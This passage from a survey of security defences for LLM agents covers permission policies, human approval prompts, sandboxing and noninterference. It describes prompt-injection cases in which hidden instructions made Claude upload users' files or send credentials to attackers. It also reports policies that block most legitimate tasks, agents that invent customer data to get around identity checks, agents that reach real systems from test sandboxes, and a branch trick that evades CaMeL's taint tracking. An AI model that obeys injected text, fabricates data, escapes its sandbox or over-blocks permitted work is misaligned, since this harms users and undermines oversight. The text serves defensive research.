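| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The office suite lowers all three averages but provides no evidence about Progent, because the model ignored the injections there even without a defence. For the bank and Slack alone, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

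The adaptive attack probably did worse than the ordinary one on Slack because its milder wording was less likely to persuade the agent. It was a single handwritten template, whereas Nasr and colleagues broke other defences with long automated searches. The reproduction used only eight user tasks per workplace and is unreviewed. Its authors work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle. The reproduction is mild evidence that Progent works with a weak model, but it doesn't show that Progent would withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues themselves say they didn't test attacks that use only calls the policy already allows, which may be more dangerous.

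In this test, the protection reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### Over-blocking on AgentDyn

Rules written from the user's request work less well when the steps of a task depend on data the agent finds along the way. For example, an agent buying a lamp online may find at the checkout that it has to log in and then enter a one-time code the shop has emailed. A policy based on the request to buy a lamp may not allow the agent to read the mailbox.

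Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a benchmark from such cases. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life. They take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and all of them require the agent to revise its plan along the way. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. (Costa and colleagues, who used a different criterion, classified 20 as data dependent.)

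Progent blocked most attacks on AgentDyn, but it also prevented the agents from completing most of their tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | With Progent | Attack success: no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues found that the rule-writing model had difficulty assigning permissions when there were many tools. Its mistakes accumulated over a long task until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. CaMeL, which fixes its program before reading any data, completed no tasks with any of the models.

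*AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for injection defences, reports that the user's request fully specifies only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, which helps to explain these results. In another 30 the request leaves some arguments open, and in the remaining 12 it leaves open which actions the agent should take. No person or program could write exactly the right permissions for those 42 tasks from the request alone.

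A real user might have let some of the failed tasks finish by granting a missing permission. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation, because otherwise they often stopped to ask, which ended the run. The models are also old, and a current one might write better rules. The problem of open-ended requests would remain, but a shop could reduce it by writing rules for its common procedures in advance, such as one that lets the agent read login codes sent from the shop's own address.

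### When a blocked agent can't find another way

A block helps the user only if the agent then finds a permitted way to finish the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agents must follow company rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. There were no attackers, so all the violations were the agents' own.

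The agents ran on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one version, the agent's tool calls ran directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action before it ran. The checker's instructions included the company's rules in only one of these two versions. If the check found a problem, the agent could revise its proposal. Each version was run three times on 165 tasks with each model, for a total of 2,970 runs.

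On the retail tasks, the checks intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed. Even so, in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed correctly and without a violation.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Safely, general checker | Safely, checker with company rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
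| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The checks didn't cause these low rates, since almost no tasks ended safely without them either. They mostly failed to turn unsafe successes into safe ones, because the agent usually didn't find a compliant alternative. In one airline case it did. The agent tried to change a flight before verifying the customer's identity, the checker flagged the call, and the agent asked for her passport number and finished the task safely.

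The agents also invented data. In one retail run, a customer hesitated to give her details, so the agent searched for a John Doe with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted these details, and the agent completed the task without verifying who the customer was. Sah and colleagues found invented or ungrounded data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

That figure is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1% unless the rate leaves out most of the invented data. If about one violation per run got through and this was only 6% of the total, the checker would have rejected around 15 proposals per run. But Sah and colleagues recorded only about 2,400 rejections or short series of rejections across all 1,980 checked runs. So the checker probably caught the violations visible in the proposed call and missed those that depended on where an identifier came from.

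Ordinary code could catch many of these. Sah and colleagues suggest rejecting any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result, a simple rule about origin that they didn't test. Their checker was a language model, so it wasn't a reference monitor in Anderson's sense. It also let an action through after three objections in a row, though this affected only 28 runs.

Sah and colleagues call the overhead of such checks the "verifier tax". The checks multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call the relationship between blocked actions and safe completion the most consequential finding in the 38 studies they reviewed, but note that it rests on Sah and colleagues' study alone. Larger models may recover much better after a block. Both models tested were also poor at the tasks, so the study can't show how much a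 capable agent would lose by following the rules.

### Asking a person

A policy can also require a person to confirm a call, as the shop's rule does for refunds over $50. This works best when the person has information the harness lacks, such as whether a customer's complaint is genuine. The person is unlikely to catch a harmful action if the confirmation prompt omits the facts that make it harmful.

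*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. An injection makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The user can recognise the problem only if she learns how the agent made the file.

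Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests like this, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
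| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly seems to have helped, but the benefit of the consequence statement over the plain log is less certain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They probably did better than ordinary users would, because their task was to review requests, and half of those were harmful. In everyday use almost every request is legitimate, so people are tempted to approve the next one without reading it.

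There is some evidence of this kind of approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, actions ran with automatic approval. Some users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that many coding agents also let developers approve certain actions in advance. This reduces the number of prompts, but each such setting is a policy rule and needs the same care as the others.

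Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they wrote 22% fewer line-specific comments in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have been writing better code, which would justify both changes. The study is also only indirect evidence about prompts to approve tool calls, because reviewing code is slower and more deliberate than answering such a prompt.

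An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately by making the agent request the same approval repeatedly. In simulations reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this attack always succeeded against an imperfect approver when repeated requests were unlimited, and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when they were limited. The approvers were programs, so these rates depend on assumptions about how people behave. The same system needed only 0.75 approval prompts per ordinary AgentDojo task, but fewer prompts help only if they cover the actions that matter.

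Fixed rules should therefore block what is never acceptable, leaving approval prompts for rare decisions that a person can judge. People often can't judge whether to let a program run. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the command doesn't show what the script will do, and approving it lets the script do anything its permissions allow. The harness has to limit those permissions separately, with a sandbox.

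## Running tools in a sandbox

Rules on authorised calls can't check the dozens of programs a single test command may start. A sandbox limits what these programs can reach while they run. If a private key is outside those limits, no program in the sandbox can read it, regardless of who wrote the program or how harmless the command looked.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the language model as an "untrusted code generator" and count the sandbox among the components on which the whole system's security depends. A sandbox can limit five things:

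| Limit on | Example | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Programs may write only in the project's folder | A script deletes the user's other documents |
| Network | Programs may connect only to a package registry | A script sends data to a stranger's server |
| Credentials | Programs receive a placeholder instead of the real password | A script steals the password |
| System calls | Programs may not use rarely needed functions of the operating system | A script exploits a flaw in one of those functions |
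| Computing resources | Programs may use 64 MB of memory and four processes | A script copies itself until the machine freezes |

Sandboxing alone can't ensure that an agent's actions are appropriate. If an agent's job includes sending email, the sandbox has to allow connections to the mail server, which lets through messages to strangers as well as colleagues. The harness still needs policy rules or labels to distinguish between the two.

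*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the user's machine from the boundary between the sandbox and all other machines. Access across both needs to be limited. If the sandbox protected only the user's machine, a script couldn't delete the user's photos, but it could still send out the whole project folder or attack someone else's server.

### What a confined program shares with the host

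The host is the machine that runs the sandbox. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the files, memory and network, and programs request access to them through system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host a confined program can still access. This matters because a flaw in any shared part may let the program escape.

The lightest sandboxes run the program as an ordinary process and have the host's kernel enforce extra rules on it. On Linux, Landlock restricts which files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp blocks selected system calls. Bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the file system and, optionally, a separate network with no outside connection. macOS has a comparable framework called Seatbelt.

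*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces all rules known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. For rules that depend on what the program does, such as where it tries to connect, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. A hostile program might swap a permitted address for another after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel uses it. To prevent this, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and opens the connection itself.

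A container gives a program its own file tree, process list and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel between them, an ordinary program that intercepts system calls, so the confined code has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. A virtual machine goes further by running its own complete kernel, which the processor's hardware isolates from the host. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote for its cloud, creates small virtual machines with only a few simulated devices.

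WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. A runtime executes the program and gives it a fixed set of functions to call, so the runtime, rather than the operating system, enforces the sandbox boundary. This suits small, self-contained tools, but running a project's test suite this way would typically require first porting the shell, compiler and libraries it calls.

| Mechanism | What the program shares with the host | Main weakness |
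|---|---|---|
| Process limits (Landlock, seccomp, bubblewrap, Seatbelt) | The kernel, and any files and network access the rules allow | A kernel flaw can defeat the rules |
| Container | The kernel and any mounted folders | A flaw in the kernel or the container software |
| gVisor | The kernel, but mostly through gVisor | Some programs run slowly or not at all |
| Firecracker | The hardware and the program that manages the virtual machine | A flaw in that program; no graphics processors |
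| WebAssembly | The runtime and the functions it offers | A flaw in the runtime; few ordinary tools run in it |

The rows are ranked only roughly. Prasakis considers containers weaker than small virtual machines but finds Seatbelt harder to place, because it shares the host's kernel yet enforces a detailed policy there. A sandbox's rules matter as much as its mechanism. A virtual machine with the user's entire home directory mounted protects her files less well than a bubblewrap sandbox that exposes one folder.

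### Start-up and running costs

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds per command becomes noticeable. Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on a Linux workstation. It took about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock, which accounted for about 5 of them, and roughly 44 times as long, or about a quarter of a second, with the container system Docker. At 30 commands a minute, Docker would add about eight seconds of waiting each minute and Sandlock about 0.15 seconds. A harness can avoid most of Docker's delay by keeping one container open for the whole session, but then a file left behind by one command can affect the next.

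AWS gives a start-up time of under 125 milliseconds for Firecracker on one of its large servers. The measurement ends when the first program inside the virtual machine starts, so it excludes the time needed to load the developer's tools. Wang and Zheng used different hardware, so the figure doesn't show that Firecracker is faster than Docker. They list about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and similar tools and 200 for gVisor, but they don't describe how they obtained these numbers.

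A sandbox's overhead depends on what the program does. In Wang and Zheng's test, the database Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as without a sandbox, within measurement error, but handled about 76% as many requests in Docker. When Sandlock's supervisor had to check every network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That delay hardly matters for an agent, whose requests to a language model take at least a tenth of a second. But Wang and Zheng were testing their own tool, and Redis isn't a typical build job. Firecracker's own process adds at most 5 MiB of memory to a small virtual machine, although each machine also needs memory for its kernel and programs.

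Sandboxing has some drawbacks that such tests don't measure. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes two in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and left only the code execution inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, which Anthropic partly addresses by letting administrators retrieve logs afterwards.

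Anthropic sandboxes tools differently in each of its main products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code uses process limits because developers need it to work quickly on their own files. Cowork uses a full virtual machine, partly because office workers often can't judge whether a shell command is safe.

### How Claude Code and Codex confine commands

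Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that edit a developer's files and run commands on her machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and it doesn't work on Windows without the Linux subsystem.

With the sandbox on, commands can write to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. By default they can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. The limits cover every program a shell command starts. They don't cover Claude Code's built-in file and web tools, which follow permission rules, or local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points), which have the user's full access. To confine these too, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or a similar sandbox.

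Sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections and checks each hostname against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and in the ordinary interactive mode Claude Code asks the user about each new domain.

A user can protect secrets either by blocking credential files and removing secret variables before a command starts, or by masking the secrets. With masking, the command receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to permitted hosts. A script can therefore use an access token for a code-hosting site without receiving the token itself. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, a feature that Anthropic still labels experimental. Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets, so it protects only those that the user names.

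Codex has stricter defaults. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a local sandbox that is on by default, lets commands write only in the workspace and gives them no network access. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. If a command needs the network, Codex asks the user. A separate web search tool normally reads from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces contact with live pages but doesn't make the results trustworthy.

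| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off | On |
| Network, once the sandbox is on | Proxy with an empty list of allowed domains | None |
| If the user allows more | One domain at a time | Unrestricted, unless she also sets up domain rules |
| Secrets | The user can block or mask them | The user can block files that contain them |
| If the sandbox can't enforce its rules | Commands run without it if it fails to start, unless the user changes a setting | Codex refuses to run the command |

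The last entry for Codex comes from OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes a newer rule system that is still in beta. In this system, too, turning on the network without domain rules gives unrestricted access.

Codex also runs in OpenAI's cloud. As OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains, a setup script first installs the project's dependencies with full internet access. OpenAI then removes the environment's secrets before the agent starts, and the agent has no internet access by default. An attacker who injects instructions into the agent's input therefore can't use it to read those secrets or, by default, to send data over the internet. But the setup script runs with both the secrets and internet access, so a malicious package could steal a secret during installation.

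A sandbox can also reduce the number of approval prompts, because commands can run freely inside its boundary. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, and that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%. But fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users in a survey by Prasakis ran their agents in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his professional network, a start-up community and his university. Some Codex users may also have been using a sandbox without knowing it.

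### A build script that steals a key

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run the tests in an unfamiliar repository. Her home directory contains a private key for her company's servers. The repository's build script, which runs before the tests, tries to read the key and send it to an attacker's server.

This attack doesn't need a prompt injection. The agent does what the developer asked and the script carries out the attack, so even a model that ignored every hidden instruction would not prevent it.

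| Set-up | Can the script read the key? | Can it send the key to the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Yes | Yes |
| Container with open network and the home directory mounted | Yes | Yes |
| Container with open network and only the repository mounted | No | It has no key to send |
| File and network limits, with Claude Code's default reading rules | Yes | Only if the developer approves the attacker's domain |
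| The same limits, with the key's folder blocked | No | It has no key to send |
| Virtual machine with an outbound allowlist | No, because the key stays on the host | It has no key to send |

Without a sandbox, the script has all of the developer's access, so it could delete her files or install a program that keeps running after the tests.

In a container, the result depends on what the developer mounts (makes available inside it). If she mounts only the repository, the script finds no key. But because the network is open, the script can still send out the source code and any access tokens she has passed to the container, and it may be able to reach other machines on the company's network.

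Under Claude Code's process limits, the script can read the key by default but can't contact the attacker. The proxy holds the connection while Claude Code asks the developer about the domain. If she mistakes it for a download site and approves it, the script can send the key to the attacker. If the script instead fails because it can't connect, Claude Code may propose running the command again outside the sandbox, since some legitimate tools don't work inside it. Her approval would give the script the same access as in the first row. Blocking access to the key's folder protects the key if she wrongly approves a domain, but not if the script runs outside the sandbox. She can turn off these retries to prevent that.

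Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a system close to the last row of the table. The tests would run as follows:

1. The system copies the repository into a Firecracker virtual machine but leaves out credential files and the project's version history. The developer's home directory stays on the host.
2. The virtual machine has no network card. Programs inside it can contact other machines only through a proxy on the host.
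3. The tests download their dependencies from a registry on the allowlist. If the registry requires an access token, the proxy adds the real one to the request, and the virtual machine holds only a placeholder.
4. The build script looks for the key and finds nothing. When it tries to contact the attacker's server, which isn't on the allowlist, the proxy waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve the connection.
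5. After the tests, the changed files come back as a patch. A separate program checks each file against a policy before the system writes it to the developer's copy.

The script could still send source code to an allowed destination, or hide malicious code in a file that passes the check. Ghosh states that the system controls which hosts the agent can contact but not what it sends to them. Tracekit Box is also a first version. It passes all 13 of its end-to-end checks, which include attempts to reach a forbidden address and to use a secret in the wrong place, but Ghosh designed these checks himself.

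With Sandlock, another option is to run each step of a task under different limits. One step could download the packages without access to private files, and another could run the tests without a network. The kernel then keeps either step from having both access to private data and a way to send it out, two of the three conditions for data theft. Wang and Zheng note that this controls what each step can reach but not what it passes on. A hostile package from the first step could still sabotage the tests in the second.

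### An allowed destination that accepts the attacker's uploads

Sandboxes also fail in practice. Prasakis and Ghosh both mention OpenAI's 2026 disclosure that its agents had reached real systems from test and training environments. More ordinary failures fall into a few classes, and the hardest to avoid involves a destination that the agent needs to reach.

Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could only connect to destinations on an allowlist. The list had to include Anthropic's own API because Cowork depends on it. Outside researchers placed a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and an access key for their own account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account through Anthropic's file service. The proxy enforcing the allowlist let the data through because the destination was on the list.

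Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry grants the use of every function at that address, including uploads to other people's accounts. It added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of other customers, but code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with it.

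TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reports that the security company Oasis found the same route in claude.ai. The code sandbox blocked other outside servers but allowed connections to Anthropic's interface. A prepared link could open a chat with hidden instructions that made Claude search the user's earlier conversations and upload what it found to the attacker's account. When the article was published, Anthropic had fixed the flaw that allowed hidden instructions and was still working on the upload route.

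Long allowlists make such gaps more likely. Willison counted 71 domains in the list of common package sites that Codex's cloud version offered in 2025. Some package services fetch data from other sites on request, and Ghosh warns that they can relay private data to a third party. Codex's cloud version also lets operators restrict requests to methods meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads. But a read request can still carry data in its web address, so the restriction reduces leaks without fully preventing them.

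A proxy that inspects each request can allow downloads and block uploads. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the proxy has to decrypt it first, and the programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's own certificate. Without decryption, a proxy can normally read only the server's name. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox that deliberately leaves traffic encrypted so that the proxy can't read the content. Tracekit Box decrypts connections to hosts for which it holds a secret. On other encrypted connections, it normally checks only the host, the port and the server's name.

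The destination's owner can sometimes offer a better fix by issuing a token that works only for one account and one kind of request. The proxy can then reject requests that don't carry that token, much as Anthropic's proxy does. Otherwise, the operator has to assume that any allowed destination might receive anything in the sandbox.

### Name lookups and changing addresses

Before a program connects to a website, it usually has to look up the numerical address behind the site's name. The lookup may pass through several servers and end at one that the domain's owner controls. The name can therefore carry data to that owner, even if a firewall blocks the connection to the site.

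The most reliable fix is to allow no name lookups from inside the sandbox. In Tracekit Box, a proxy on the host machine does the lookups, and if a name isn't on the allowlist, the proxy looks it up only after a person approves the connection. Claude Code's sandbox is similar. On Linux, it runs commands in a separate network that can reach the outside only through a proxy, so programs can't send lookups themselves.

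A second problem is that a permitted name can lead to a forbidden address. An attacker who controls a domain can point its name to a machine on the company's internal network or, in the cloud, to the metadata service, an internal address from which programs can often obtain credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to the metadata service, but it lets a permitted name resolve to a private company address.

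The attacker can also change the address between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. Tracekit Box prevents this by connecting to the exact address it checked, and Sandlock does so by looking up each permitted name once at the start and keeping the result. OpenAI says that Codex's check reduces the risk of rebinding but does not remove it, and advises operators who face hostile name servers to add controls at a lower level of the network.

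### Flaws in the kernel or the container software

All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose them all. The software that starts and manages containers has flaws too. *Steerability via constraints* cites known vulnerabilities even in rootless Podman, a container system designed to run without administrator rights. The paper's system therefore uses a virtual machine where full isolation is wanted and keeps containers for jobs that need a graphics processor, which is hard to pass through to a virtual machine.

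Process limits also depend on the kernel. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock does not defend against kernel vulnerabilities, and they recommend small virtual machines for services that run hostile code from many customers side by side. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise advises developers to run agents' code in isolated environments such as virtual machines, and to use separate environments for users who mustn't share data.

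The program that manages a virtual machine can have flaws too. Firecracker includes a tool called the jailer that confines this program, so an attacker who breaks out of the virtual machine doesn't immediately control the host. The first version of Tracekit Box doesn't use the jailer yet. Operators can reduce the remaining risk by installing updates promptly and keeping valuable secrets off the host.

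For most operators, though, newly written parts probably deserve more attention than the kernel. Anthropic reports that the established components in its products, such as gVisor, seccomp and virtual machine software, were dependable, but its own allowlist proxy failed. This is one company's account of the failures it knows about, but the conclusion is plausible because attackers have tested the established tools for years.

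### Folders that expose too much

A sandbox protects only what the operator leaves outside it. The simplest mistake is to mount a whole home directory when the task needs one project folder. A less obvious problem is that a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) can lead out of a permitted folder. Anthropic warns that software must follow such links before checking whether a path is allowed.

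Sharing the socket that programs use to control Docker on the host is also risky. Code with access to it can have Docker start a new container that can reach other parts of the machine. OpenAI therefore calls access to such sockets an escape hatch and advises using it sparingly.

Write access creates a delayed risk, because a script in the sandbox can alter a build file that the developer may later run outside it. Codex and Claude Code both keep some sensitive paths inside the project read-only, including their own settings. Claude Code also protects shell start-up files and Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control system runs automatically at certain points. Neither tool can protect every file that someone might later execute, because a coding agent needs to edit such files.

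Sharing a folder with tighter permissions helps when the task allows it. Cowork lets users mount a folder as read-only, or as writable but without permission to delete. In *Steerability via constraints*, the agent can only read the original repository, and it makes its own copy to work on.

### Settings that switch the protection off

The documentation for both coding agents describes settings that can undo the sandbox without the user noticing. By default, Claude Code runs commands unprotected if a program the sandbox needs is missing. A general rule that approves a command also approves running it again outside the sandbox without a prompt. A user can also exclude a tool from the sandbox completely. If that tool reads its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can write instructions into that file and have the tool carry them out with the user's full access.

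Masking can similarly leave secrets exposed. If the user gives a pattern to find the password in a file and it matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the entire file readable by default. If the user doesn't list the hosts that may receive the real value, the proxy sends it to any allowed domain that a masked request goes to.

Code can also run before the protection starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that worked before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, an attacker put a settings file containing a hook into a repository. Claude Code read the file at start-up and ran the hook before the user could say whether they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user accepts the project.

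An attacker may also trick the user into launching the attack. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but contained an instruction for Claude Code to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model had little reason to refuse because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have stopped the attack.

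Companies can reduce such mistakes with central settings that individual users and projects can't loosen. For Claude Code, these settings can require the sandbox, stop the program if the sandbox fails to start, and forbid runs outside it. OpenAI describes similar rules for its own staff, under which Codex must run inside its sandbox, can connect to expected destinations but not unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar domains.

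Operators should also test the sandbox's limits from inside it. Anthropic's documentation suggests asking Claude to run a few harmless probe commands, because a command that the user types herself usually runs outside the sandbox and so doesn't test it. Wang and Zheng ran ten such checks on Sandlock, including reading a forbidden file and connecting to an unlisted host, and all gave the expected result. The developer with the private key could place a dummy key beside the real one and have a test script try to read the dummy and send it to a server she controls.

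## Proving that an agent does not leak or obey untrusted data

Testing a sandbox with a dummy key shows whether one script can steal one file. A proof can cover every possible script and file, but it needs an exact definition of what must not happen. For information-flow control, the standard definition is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that secret inputs not affect public outputs and that untrusted inputs not affect trusted outputs.

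### Comparing two runs

Noninterference compares two runs of the same program. Suppose a bank's agent can read a customer's balance and update a public web page. The balance is $100 in the first run and $1 million in the second, and everything else is the same. If the page differs between the runs, the balance has influenced it, and a visitor to the page can learn something about the balance.

In symbols, let x ~ y mean that x and y look the same to an observer who can see only public data. A program f satisfies noninterference if, for all inputs x and y,

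x ~ y implies f(x) ~ f(y).

The definition for integrity is the same, except that the observer sees only trusted data. Suppose Ann asks an agent to find Bob's email about their meeting and send him a reminder. Bob's email is harmless in one run, but in a second run it also contains an instruction to cancel the meeting. If the harness labels the reminder's subject and body as trusted, they must be the same in both runs. If the agent took Bob's address from the email, the address is untrusted and may differ.

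The definition doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, so a proof of noninterference also covers injections that nobody has thought of yet.

### Random outputs and runs that stop

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so two runs can differ even with identical inputs. A probabilistic version of noninterference therefore compares how likely each public output is. If an agent greets rich customers with "Good morning" 70% of the time and poor ones 30% of the time, it leaks information about their wealth, even though a single greeting proves little.

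A harness may stop a run when a tool call breaks the policy. Whether this happens can depend on a secret, so a missing reply can reveal something about that secret. Most systems tolerate this and aim for termination-insensitive noninterference, which allows a secret to influence whether a run finishes but nothing else. For a program without randomness, this means that if two runs differ only in their secrets and both finish, their public outputs must match.

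This exception is harder to combine with random outputs. The table shows two invented agents that answer a public question while holding a secret bit.

| Agent | Secret bit | Answers yes | Answers no | Stops without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| First | 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Second | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second | 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |

The first agent should pass, because the secret only makes some runs stop before answering no. The second should fail, because the secret changes the answer itself. A test that compared only finished runs would wrongly fail the first agent, which answers yes in 50% of those runs when the secret bit is 0 and 71% when it is 1.

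Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tried that comparison in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* and rejected it. They instead call two distributions μ and ν compatible if they could become equal if some of the stopped runs went on to finish. This means there is a third distribution, ω, that gives every output at least as much probability as μ and ν do and whose total is at most 100%. For the first agent, an ω of 50% yes and 50% no works. For the second, ω would need at least 70% yes and 50% no, which adds up to 120%, so no such ω exists.

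This definition also limits the leak. If div(μ) is the probability that a run with distribution μ never finishes, then compatible distributions satisfy

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2,

where the sum is over the public outputs q. For the first agent, both sides are 15%. An agent that always finishes can't leak anything, while one that often stops may leak quite a lot. Garby and colleagues later found that Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar had proposed essentially the same property in 2011.

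### Explicit secrecy in FIDES

FIDES, Microsoft's planner that hides untrusted data in variables, is based on a weaker property called explicit secrecy. This property requires the exact steps of one run to produce the same public results when applied to two starting states that differ only in their secrets. It is meant to rule out direct copying, such as pasting a salary into a public message, but it doesn't compare runs that take different steps.

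Suppose an agent reads a confidential medical result and, if it is positive, books an appointment with a cancer specialist in a shared calendar. The booking contains no secret text, and repeating the same steps always creates the same entry, so explicit secrecy holds. Colleagues who see the calendar can still infer the result. Noninterference would rule this out, because changing the result changes the calendar. An operator could write a FIDES policy that blocks the booking, but explicit secrecy doesn't require one.

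Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because they consider full noninterference too restrictive. Under full noninterference, an agent that had called a tool that might read secret data could then use almost no tool that might write public data. The design of TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for smartphones, reflects the same compromise. The analysis by Costa and colleagues also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and does not cover leaks through timing or the length of network messages.

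Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest when data can become instructions, as it can in an agent, because a program's choices can then leak data efficiently. They also say FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent loop, but the property that Costa and colleagues define is weaker than noninterference, at least for confidentiality.

### A secret that leaks through a skipped line

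CaMeL, which has a model write a program before it reads any outside data, tries to track branches. When a condition depends on a secret, CaMeL treats the code inside the branch as secret too. If a program sends an email only when the account balance exceeds a threshold, CaMeL blocks the email even if the text contains nothing private.

Garby and colleagues found that a program can get around this by changing variables inside the branches and sending the email afterwards. The trick goes back to J. S. Fenton in 1974, and Denning rewrote it for conventional programming languages. In outline, the program is:

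```
tmp = true
rich = true
if balance > threshold: tmp = false
if tmp: rich = false
if rich: send the email
```

The variables start out public. The table follows their values and labels through both possible runs.

| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Start | tmp and rich are true and public | tmp and rich are true and public |
| First condition | The assignment runs, so tmp becomes false and secret | The program skips the assignment, so tmp stays true and public |
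| Second condition | The program skips the assignment, so rich stays true and public | The assignment runs, so rich becomes false and stays public |
| Email | Sent | Not sent |

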